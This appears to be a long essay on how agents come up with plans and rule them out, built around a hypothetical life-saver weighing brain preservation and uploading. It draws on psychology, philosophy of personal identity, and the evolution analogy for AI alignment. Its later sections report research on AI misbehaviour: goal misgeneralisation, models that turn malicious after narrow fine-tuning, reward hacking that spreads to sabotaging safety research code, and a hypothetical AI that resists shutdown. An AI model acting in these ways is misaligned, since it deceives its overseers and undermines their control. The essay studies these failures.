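Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, gave people short stories, like one about someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and asked which actions were possible. Some actions were ordinary, such as hailing a taxi, while others were immoral (hijacking a car), irrational (trading the car for a lift) or physically impossible (levitating). Everyone judged the same 144 actions, but half the participants had only 1.5 seconds for each answer. According to Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants in a hurry called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those with time to reflect rarely did. The time limit made no real difference to judgments of ordinary actions.

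Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people are being practical, since there is little point in spending time on things they shouldn't do. Watkins and Brandt (2019) found the effect again in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report. A journal reviews the methods of a registered report before anyone collects the data.

This seems to favour the person who replied, although the researchers suggested hijacking a car, so the participants didn't have to think of it themselves. The study shows how people classify an option at a glance, but it doesn't measure how often they would have thought of it.

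In *What Comes to Mind?* (2018), Adam Bear, Bensinger and colleagues asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for each of 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the quantities, the typical first thought fell between the average and the ideal.

The researchers then invented a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 flubbers had spent on it in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was harmful. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes in the healthy version and 34 in the harmful one. Participants' estimates of the average time were closer, at 49 and 41.

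A model that multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was fitted these answers better than one that added the two. If they were added, a very good option could come to mind even if nobody had ever seen it, but when they are multiplied, an option with a frequency of zero scores zero however good it is. The life-saver has never seen an upload, so on this model the idea would depend on a small constant that Bear and colleagues included to give every amount some chance. However, an unusual number of minutes is still on a familiar scale, and coming up with uploading takes more imagination.

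Neither study asked people to make a decision. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues did ask for decisions, in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. They rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% for suitability. Of the dishes people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability.

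Morris and colleagues explain this with *cached values*, which are stored averages of how good something has been in the past. Looking one up takes almost no effort, so people use cached values to come up with a few candidates and then work out which is best today.

The habit is hard to suppress. In another experiment, participants learned a point value for each month of the year, then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Months with higher values were more likely to come to mind, even though the researchers had stressed that the points no longer mattered. Among the months that came to mind, the points had no detectable effect on which one people chose. When the researchers asked people which meal they would *least* like someone to cook for them, dishes they liked intruded over six times as often as disliked dishes did for people looking for the best meal.

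The person who replied seems to be right that people get most of their ideas from what has worked before, not by searching for whatever they would now rate most highly. But the commenter is right that people then choose between their ideas by judging how good each would be now. They can judge an idea from a magazine or a friend in the same way. The life-saver doesn't have to invent uploading, since somebody already has, and one person can supply the idea to everyone else.

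*What comes to mind? Samples from relevance-based feature spaces* proposes a rival explanation of these results, in which people think of whatever is most relevant to a category, and past value matters only because it is often relevant. Nautilus magazine describes a study in which people imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. People thought of large, dangerous animals first and only then settled on something cute. If this explanation is right, someone thinking about ways to cheat death might well think of uploading early, because it is a striking example.

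People can also change what they think about to suit the problem. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, gave participants an unfinished block puzzle and six pieces to choose from. Larger pieces earned more points if they fitted, which participants had to check by rotating them in their heads. Participants usually thought about the large pieces first. When the researchers changed the puzzle to make it more useful to know which pieces to avoid, participants thought about the unpromising ones instead. A cautious life-saver could likewise deliberately look for terrible plans so as to recognise them later.

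### Plans that people consider and reject

In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson described a surgeon with five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man who has come in for a check-up is a match for all of them. The surgeon could save the five by killing him and transplanting his organs into them.

Almost everyone says that the surgeon must not do this, although it would leave four more people alive. Hardly anyone changes their answer when told that nobody would ever find out, so their objection can't just be that other patients would hear about the killing, stay away from hospitals and die. They must care about something besides the number of survivors, such as the young man's right not to have his body used for parts.

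Someone could reply that this isn't a second value, because saving lives, properly understood, excludes murder. Specificationists would describe that as making the value more definite. Either way, the agent needs an objection to killing. A surgeon who cared only about the number of people alive could reflect for a week and find nothing wrong with the plan, and he might spend that time working out how to conceal the killing.

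People might refuse simply because they dislike taking action. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes this dislike from respect for moral norms. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* describes a version with six dilemmas, one of them about a transplant, each in four variants. The variants differ in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action, and in whether its benefits are larger or smaller than its harms. Someone who refuses in every variant probably dislikes taking action, while someone who refuses only when a norm forbids the action is responding to norms.

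*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used this kind of test to study reflection. In three experiments in the United States and Britain, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. The effect didn't show up in the traditional measure, which only records whether people favour the greater good when a norm forbids the action. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* used a traditional measure like this one and found that time pressure made no statistically significant difference. People chose the greater good in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and in 45.3% when they had to wait.

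A follower of Kant would say that reason alone forbids using the young man merely as a means, so any agent that reflected well enough would discover the prohibition, even if it started without one. These experiments neither refute nor support that claim, because the participants presumably knew that killing is wrong before they started reflecting.

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a person's existing plans filter the options they consider next. A surgeon who has decided to spend Saturday at his daughter's wedding doesn't weigh an extra shift against it, because the shift conflicts with his plan. Unless something serious makes him reconsider, he doesn't have to decide again how to spend the day.

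Bratman's filter removes options that conflict with what a person has already decided, so it doesn't remove an option just for being strange. A life-saver who has promised this year's money to the lifeboats has a reason to ignore the freezers. But if the life-saver has only resolved to save as many people as possible, the freezing plan passes the filter.

People can reject an action at a deeper level than their plans. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, said that a person might find certain actions *unthinkable* and regard it as dishonourable even to treat them as options. Harry Frankfurt described a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption, but finds that she can't do it when the moment comes. She discovers how much she cares about keeping the child, though she has found no mistake in her reasoning.

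Frankfurt's example fits the view that people reject a plan because of something they already care about. It also shows that people can reflect on a plan without noticing what that something is. A life-saver might approve of uploading in the abstract and then be unable to hand over their own dying father. So an agent that decides by imagining outcomes in advance will sometimes get its own values wrong.

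The cases of the surgeon, the wedding guest and the mother suggest that reflection rules out a means only if something the agent already values or believes counts against it. Uploading is a good test because the objection to the surgeon's plan doesn't obviously apply. Freezing people who have already died doesn't kill anyone. But if doctors had to start while patients were still alive, to protect their brains, the procedure would kill them unless they survived as uploads.

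### Whether an upload is the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers stepping into the machine and carries on with the traveller's life, so it may seem that the traveller has gone to Mars. In another version, the scanner leaves the original traveller alive but with a damaged heart. He can talk to his replica while he waits to die, and he is unlikely to feel that he will survive through the replica.

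Copies cause a further problem. If a computer ran two emulations of the same brain, they couldn't both be the original person, because they would then be the same person as each other, and someone could delete one while the other kept running.

Parfit concluded that psychological connection matters in survival, rather than identity. Someone in the future must be connected in the right way to the person now, through memories, intentions and character, but any cause of that connection will do. A life-saver who agrees can accept that an upload isn't strictly the same person and still set *w*, the worth of an upload compared with an ordinary life saved, close to 1. But if a person is a living organism, that organism has died, and making something with its memories doesn't save it.

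The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed a slower method that makes survival easier to believe in. A tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. The process repeats with other neurons until a computer does all the work of the brain. If this took several years, and the patient carried on with work and family life throughout, it would be hard to say what day they died.

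The absence of a single step at which the person dies doesn't prove that they survived. A man can go bald even though losing any one hair doesn't make him bald. Frozen heads also wouldn't get this gradual treatment. The brain would have stopped long before anyone scanned it, so the life-saver also has to believe that neither the speed of the change nor the gap in brain activity matters.

Some evidence suggests that a gap in brain activity is harmless on its own. *Structural brain preservation* points out that in some operations surgeons cool patients until their brains have no electrical activity, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Those patients wake up with the same brain, though, so their recovery doesn't show that a person could survive the move to a computer.

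Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), more respondents thought of uploading as death than as survival, though a sizeable minority chose survival. Some people are much more confident in uploading. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about the person they are today. The survey's author was baffled, and wondered whether they would accept a 1% chance of dying today as readily as a 1% chance of that simulated person dying in 200 years. People who answer a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, are not representative of the public.

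### Disgust and science fiction

Most people who have an opinion about uploading didn't get it from Parfit. The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found more approval among people who were familiar with science fiction or anxious about death, and less among people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a great deal about moral purity. Religious people were less approving in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the researchers suggest that uploading promises a kind of secular afterlife but may clash with common intuitions about souls.

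Disgust could therefore stop a life-saver from adopting the freezing plan, much as respect for the young man stops the surgeon. But disgust may hold up less well under reflection than respect does. The life-saver might ask what squeamishness about sex has to do with whether a computer can preserve somebody's mind. Disgust can also fade as people get used to things. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* notes that eyeglasses were once controversial, and that people generally accept pacemakers even though other devices inside the body still repel them.

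Approval of mind uploading needs scrutiny too, because enjoying novels about uploads is no evidence that uploads are alive. In *The shallow of your smile*, a study of 303 people's attitudes to devices that alter a speaker's voice, people who knew more science fiction were more accepting of the devices. Perhaps they are comfortable with strange technology in general and have no particular view about what a person is. The finding is a correlation, so science fiction may not have changed their attitudes.

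A life-saver who learned all this might trust their own reaction to uploading less. Reflection could make them more willing to consider uploading if the idea had repelled them, or less willing if they had grown up on stories about uploads, so it does not inherently favor familiar means.

### What neuroscientists expect

The life-saver might also reject the plan because it won't work. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about what it would take to recover memories from a preserved brain, and asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which uses chemicals to fix the brain's structure in place before cooling it. The median estimate was a 40% chance that a brain preserved this way could, in theory, provide enough information for an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The estimate rose to 62% if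 researchers had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells beforehand. The median respondent gave even odds that someone would emulate a human brain by about 2125, and a 10% chance by 2075.

Respondents disagreed a lot more than these medians suggest. The median answer on whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists contacted replied. The invitation didn't mention brain preservation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts were especially keen to reply. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an obvious interest in the subject.

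The direct evidence is also thin. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which worms learned a behaviour and still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. The worms have about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

The 40% estimate is much higher than the 5% chance in the calculation about lifeboats and freezers, but it assumes that the preservation goes perfectly. A real patient may lie for hours without blood reaching the brain. Suppose the life-saver starts from 40% and gives a 50% chance to each of three conditions: that the preservation is good enough in practice, that the company keeps the freezer running for a century, and that someone then builds the technology and uses it on the people in storage. The chance of success is then 0.4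 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5% again.

None of these estimates helps with *w*, because the survey defined a successful emulation by its internal causal structure and behaviour, and included no question about whether the emulation would be the same person.

### Planners with more time

Participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments typically reported considering two to four options. The researchers ran simulations to show why that might be sensible. Their simulated agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be today takes one unit, and performing an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it has time to act only once. If it relies only on cached values, it can act 41 times, but it often chooses badly. The agent did best by considering between two and 12 actions, unless cached values were a perfect guide.

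That result depends on how much value the agent gives up by thinking. Suppose the actions' values follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and cached values have a correlation of 0.5 with today's values. The table shows roughly what the agent's total value would be if evaluating an action subtracted one unit, and if it subtracted a thousandth of a unit.

| Actions considered | Average value of each choice | Total at 1 unit per evaluation | Total at 0.001 units per evaluation |
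|---|---|---|---|
| None, acting on cached value alone | 1.6 | 66 | 66 |
| The 5 with the highest cached values | 2.4 | 83 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 128 |

When thinking takes little effort, the agent does best by considering every action and no longer has any reason to start from what worked before, though it does very badly with the same policy when thinking takes a lot of effort. An artificial planner that could evaluate plans a thousand times faster than a person might therefore lose the human habit of sticking to familiar ideas, unless something else in its training preserved that habit. The simulation assumes that the agent evaluates each action perfectly, so it leaves out the optimiser's curse, which would be a reason not to consider all 1,000 actions.

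Fast thinking would also weaken Bratman's filter. A person sticks to plans partly because reconsidering them takes time, so an agent that could reconsider everything in a second would have less reason to stick to its own. It might still keep a promise to the lifeboat service because other people rely on promises, but only if it cared about those people or needed their trust.

The surgeon's refusal is different, because he isn't short of time. He has thought of killing the young man, understands how it would save the five patients, and would still refuse after a year of reflection. An artificial agent with the same objection to killing could reject the plan just as firmly, however fast it thought. But in that year it would also think of many other ways to save the five, including some it had no objection to but the hospital would never have approved.

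## What the analogy with evolution shows

The commenter who told the uploading story called the plan a hack from evolution's standpoint because uploads have no genes. An emulation does literally have no chromosomes to pass on, but "evolution's standpoint" is a figure of speech, since natural selection can't disapprove of anything.

Selection is just what happens when animals with some inherited traits leave more descendants than animals with others. If 100 animals carry a version of a gene and 80 carry it in the next generation, that version has an absolute fitness of 0.8. Which version spreads depends on relative fitness. A version with an absolute fitness of 1.2 makes up a shrinking share of the population if its rival has 1.5, even though more animals carry it every generation. Selection doesn't always raise a population's average fitness, so there is no fixed score that it always raises.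 AI developers, by contrast, choose a score and adjust the system to raise it. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) explains that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past.

Taken literally, the commenter's remark would be about people who spend money on freezers that they would otherwise have spent on raising children. Suppose this tendency is genetic, and people who have it raise 1.9 children for every two that others raise. If the two groups start out equal in number and children always take after their parents, people with the tendency will make up about 7% of the population after 50 generations, or more than a thousand years. The freezing itself may make no difference, because someone who has raised three children and dies at 85 has passed on the same genes whether their head is frozen or buried.

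### Contraception

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An animal does the kinds of things that helped its ancestors reproduce, without having to work out what would help it reproduce today. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. People still like the foods that were worth seeking out when calories were scarce. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

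One critic thought this confused two levels of explanation, since the chess computer Deep Blue looked for good positions by executing instructions. The critic is right that one thing can fit both descriptions. But Deep Blue computed a score for the positions it considered, including ones nobody had seen before, while a diner's brain doesn't estimate how many copies of the diner's genes a cheeseburger will produce.

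Contraception is the best-known result of this difference. Sex often led to children in the past, so a desire for sex helped spread genes even in people who gave no thought to descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that organisms behave adaptively only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways their adaptations depend on. Contraception removes one of those resemblances, because couples who use it get the pleasure and closeness they want without a pregnancy.

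The couple know what the pill does, so they aren't deceiving themselves. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* points out that someone can understand why their desires evolved and still take the pill, because they never cared about their number of descendants. Contraception doesn't always reduce that number, since a couple who put off their first child until they can afford one may end up raising more children.

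Contraception shows that people can satisfy a desire without the reproductive success that explains why the desire exists. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent will extend a value to a new case. Sex with contraception is clearly still sex, so the couple don't have to decide whether their desire covers it, whereas the life-saver has to decide whether an upload counts as a life.

### How genes and learning produce values

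Evolution shaped human values in two stages. Genes build a reward system that makes food and company pleasant and injuries painful, and people then learn values from experience during their lives. In the interview with AXRP, Quintin Pope said that the genome determines the brain's arrangement at birth, but that this arrangement contains little information about behaviour. He thinks that most human cognition comes from learning to predict what the senses will detect, and that a smaller amount of learning from rewards directs that cognition.

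*ricraz's Shortform*, on LessWrong, quotes an account of how planning could develop this way. A child's brain has already learned to predict the results of the child's movements. If it predicts that a movement will bring a juice pouch into view, and the child makes the movement and gets some juice, the reward strengthens the habit of acting on such predictions. Many habits like this add up to a crude planner.

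Alex Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly specify many of the things people care about. People learn the concept of death, and it probably forms in different places in different brains, so the genome can't include wiring that finds the concept and attaches fear to it. Genes can still influence what people learn about death through simpler cues, such as the smell of a corpse. But if Turner is right, genes didn't determine what the life-saver would count as a life.

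AI training could correspond to either stage:

| | Training as natural selection | Training as learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | One person's brain |
| What plays the part of the training signal | Reproductive success | Signals from the brain's reward system |
| What the developers resemble | Whatever made some traits reproduce better | The genome, which sets up the reward system |
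| How uploading does by that signal | Badly, if it leaves fewer descendants | Possibly quite well |

Suppose the life-saver talks on a screen to an uploaded friend, who smiles, tells an old joke and says thank you. The life-saver's reward system would presumably respond much as it does to a video call with a living friend. So even if we judge a plan by the process that shaped the agent, which is one of the three possible standards, the result for uploading can depend on which process we mean. Uploading looks like a failure if we mean natural selection, but not if we mean the learning that taught this person to care about lives.

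That second verdict is a weak endorsement, because the reward system might respond just as strongly to an actor playing the friend, and more strongly to some drugs. Turner's point about rewards implies that people don't simply pursue this signal either. But their values are closer to it than to reproductive success, since most people enjoy being with their friends and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

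### The analogy as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training an agent very hard on one simple measure doesn't make it pursue that measure. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproductive success throughout their history, but it produced people who want many other things.

In 2022, Nate Soares used the same comparison to predict that AI will take a *sharp left turn*, in which a system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. Early humans ate because they were hungry and couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their descendants can, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

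Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and gives good answers to questions about moral dilemmas. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly become much stronger, and it begins to resist being shut down.

He expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons follow a simple logic. An agent's goals can vary freely, and nothing comparable pulls them towards what the developers want. Better thinking may even undermine restraints the developers have added, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

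The first part of this explanation fits the life-saver well, since later events can correct a wrong estimate of the odds but not a wrong *w*, the weight given to an upload. But an ordinary person can read about uploading and adopt the plan without a leap in ability, so the example gives no reason to expect the change to be sudden.

### The case against the analogy

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Brains learn far faster than genomes change. If a brain updates only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times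 faster than genes.

According to Pope, developers could repeat this only by building a learner inside another learner, with a training objective that didn't mention what they wanted. They would also have to give the inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer one, and then let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a terrible way to build a capable AI, let alone a safe one. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers have little to learn.

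Pope also objects to treating modern life as a test of values that humans acquired long ago. Each person learns from scratch, so ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs. Comparing them doesn't show what happens when one trained agent enters a new environment.

This weakens the usual argument from contraception, but not every case fits Pope's description. A woman who grew up before the pill and started taking it in the 1960s already had her values when she first heard of it. The life-saver also had values before hearing of uploading. Both cases belong to the second stage, which Pope and Turner think we should study, and neither person is acting against what their life taught them to value.

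*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that Pope was wrong to dismiss evolution as evidence merely because he could explain one development in human history, since the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. A commenter defended Pope, arguing that we already know more optimisation leads to more progress, and that in AI this predicts only that current trends will continue. An argument for a sudden jump also needs the fact that culture released about a billion times more optimisation.

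Pope seems right that once we know what caused an event, we can't use it to predict a similar event where that cause is missing. His claim that nothing in AI could have a similar effect is less convincing. He allows that progress could speed up if AIs contributed to AI research or gathered their own training data, though he expects smaller jumps that developers could study in advance. A reader commenting on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games after days of learning on its own. Another reader saw no particular reason to expect sudden jumps from this kind of learning.

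Pope also wrote before developers trained models such as R1 to reason at length. A reader later asked whether such training made evolution a better comparison, since these models think a lot between changes to their weights. But developers still reward or penalise the models' answers, so Pope's third condition doesn't hold.

Another critic of Soares's comparison pointed out that natural selection acts on an organism's behaviour as a whole, so it favours an accurate mental map only if the map leads to more descendants. A model-based AI has a separate world model, value function and planner. Developers can train the world model to predict accurately, and the AI can try out plans in it. The critic thought this separation would help an AI's good behaviour carry over to new situations, but not nearly enough, because the value function could still learn the wrong thing from mistaken or incomplete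 examples.

Someone replied that selection doesn't choose people's decisions, because it produces brains that then learn. The critic had meant the whole inherited system, including its ability to learn. Both descriptions are accurate, and the reply suggests that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for a model-based AI, because brains also learn to predict and evaluate. In an AI with separate parts, developers could at least look for *w* in the value function and try to correct it, which selection could not do.

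*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* rejects the premise that human evolution ended in failure. Human intelligence has hugely increased the number of humans, and nobody has found ruins left by another species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. This is a good reason not to treat contraception as a catastrophe for human genes. But only one species has built cities, so the lack of other ruins is weak evidence about what usually happens to species that can build them. Mass uploading could also still make human evolution a failure. If everyone uploaded and nobody had biological children, human genes would disappear, even if the uploads were happy.

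### Whether a value's origin is a reason to change it

Suppose the life-saver learns that people care about lives because ancestors who cared for their relatives left more descendants. This doesn't by itself give the life-saver a reason to value having descendants over saving lives. The history explains why the value exists, but any reason to act on that history must come from something the life-saver already cares about. For example, learning why people crave sugar gives someone who wants to be healthy a reason to eat less of it.

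*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* gives evolution a larger role. It seeks a scientific definition of human values that would also explain when people are wrong about them, such as when they are far from the conditions in which the values evolved. That could be a reason to check the life-saver's judgement about uploads more carefully, but showing that the judgement was wrong would require a further standard. If that standard were reproduction, it would count against contraception too.

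In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to raise a deeper doubt about *realism*, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. She starts from the claim that selection has strongly influenced what people value. A realist must then say whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value.

If evolution didn't steer people's values toward the truth about value, it would be an enormous coincidence if those values turned out to be correct. If it did, the realist presumably has to say that seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors reproduce. Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants because they fed them, whether or not they really had such a reason. She concluded that value depends on the attitudes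 of those who do the valuing. This doesn't imply that people should adopt reproduction as their goal. If Street is right, the answer about uploads depends on the life-saver's own values, made as coherent as possible.

David Enoch (2010) offered realists a reply that assumes survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that survive, so it tends to give them the belief that survival is good, which, on that assumption, happens to be true. People's values could then be roughly right even though selection never responded to any truths about value. A critic will object that Enoch assumes one of the values in doubt. Enoch can answer that nobody could defend any belief if they first had to set aside all beliefs of the same kind.

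Neither philosopher's argument settles *w*. Enoch assumes that survival is good, which leaves open whether a person survives as an upload. And if an evolutionary origin makes a value suspect, it makes both a concern for lives and a reluctance to count uploads suspect. A life-saver would need some other reason to distrust only the attitude that favoured freezing. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for choosing the values of AI systems, where the designers' own values come under the same suspicion.

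### What would change the strength of the analogy

The comparison with natural selection would strengthen if developers built systems that did most of their learning after training, kept what they learned and passed it on to their successors without anyone checking the results. It would weaken if developers continued to supervise most of the learning directly. Measuring the computing used during and after training would help in judging the comparison, because Pope's argument depends on a billionfold difference between the two stages.

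If an AI suddenly improved across many fields without new training data in them, that would support Soares, especially if its safety training stopped working at the same time. Pope expects safety training to survive most advances in capability, and he proposed testing this by applying a new technique and checking whether the old safeguards still work. If they repeatedly did, that would favour his view. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, since an AI can learn to give them as it learns anything else. He admitted that this leaves little evidence that could change sceptics' minds before a sharp left turn happens, but said he might change his own mind if AIs passed major thresholds of ability without one.

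Researchers could also compare the two readings in small simulations. They could breed one group of learning agents only by how many offspring each leaves, and train another group directly with rewards for having offspring. They would then offer both groups something like contraception, which would give the usual pleasures of mating without offspring. If only the bred agents used it, we could infer little about directly trained AI from humans' use of contraception. If both groups used it equally often, the difference between the two stages would matter less than Pope and Turner believe.

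## What trained AI systems do in unfamiliar situations

Researchers have tested many trained systems in situations absent from their training. The results bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how a value learned from narrow cases extends to new ones, as when the life-saver encounters an upload. The other is whether an agent adopts means that nobody asked for and, if so, whether its own reasoning stops it. These questions differ because an agent could understand saving a life exactly as its makers intended and still break into a pharmacy to do it.

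### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known experiment on how goals extend. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The character always started at the left of the level, and in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level.

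The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

The rewards were correct in every training level, but they couldn't distinguish valuing the coin from valuing the end of the level, because the agent always reached both together. Suppose the agent's value gives *a* points for the coin and 10 − *a* for reaching the end. Every completed training level then scores 10, whatever *a* is. Ordinary rescues likewise fit every value of *w*, the worth of an upload compared with an ordinary life saved. In the test, the agent behaved as if *a* were near zero, perhaps because running right is easier to learn than looking for a coin.

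When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

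Success rates can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. It turned back for a coin in a situation where the usual agent got stuck. Its designers built it specifically to extend concepts to new cases, so ordinary agents may not learn this way.

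Moving a coin doesn't change what it is, so CoinRun is weak evidence about new instances. In a more relevant experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't favoured colour over shape, so the preference presumably came from the way such networks learn. The life-saver faces a similar choice when it can preserve a mind without preserving the living body. But unlike the maze agent, which couldn't reason about its goal, the life-saver can consider why minds matter.

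An agent can also come to pursue a means as an end. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned rewards only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

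An experiment with the CoinRun agent also directly tested a disagreement from the LessWrong discussion. The agent was an actor trained by a critic. The critic gave its highest scores near the end of the level, and a coin's presence didn't noticeably change them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor walked through the wall in all 114 cases and kept going right, although the critic scored those positions lower. An actor that sought high scores from the critic would have stayed at the wall.

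The person who replied would expect this, since the actor repeated what had worked in training and didn't pursue the critic's score. But the actor reacted to each image of the game as it came, and the commenter's claim was about capable planners.

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal is to assume that it pursues a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. If the agent has some goal *R*, the probability of the path is

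*p*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where the sum runs over all possible goals and η(*R*) is the probability of each goal before anyone sees the path. The rival explanation averages in the same way over rules for acting that serve no goal. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% chance of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so claims about what language models pursue rest on looser evidence.

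### How narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should rule over humans. In a second set of examples, the user asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. Models trained on this set learned to write the same sort of code without becoming malicious elsewhere.

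Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). *Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend, such as making a program quit early so it appears to pass its tests. The researchers taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

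These results weaken one argument against expecting surprising plans. The person who replied expected an agent not to look for loopholes in its concept of a diamond, because training had never rewarded such a thought. But training had never rewarded sabotaging safety research either. Evidently, a habit that training strengthens in one situation can change what a model does in situations where training never rewarded anything similar.

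The sabotage earned the model nothing, though, so the results don't show a planner searching for high scores. The models seem to have learned what kind of assistant would write such code or cheat on such a test. Hiding a security flaw suggests an assistant that doesn't mind hurting people, but a helpful teacher might provide one for a class. The models learned different things from the same conduct depending on the apparent reason for it, which fits the third view, that the reasons behind a value help determine what it covers.

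Developers might be able to predict some of the ways that training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied this using 66 values that developers want their models to have. Predictions based on a model's internal activity while it applied a value were significantly better than predictions based on written descriptions of the values. So two values with similar descriptions may work quite differently inside a model, and developers may not be able to tell from the words "save lives" what a model will count as a life.

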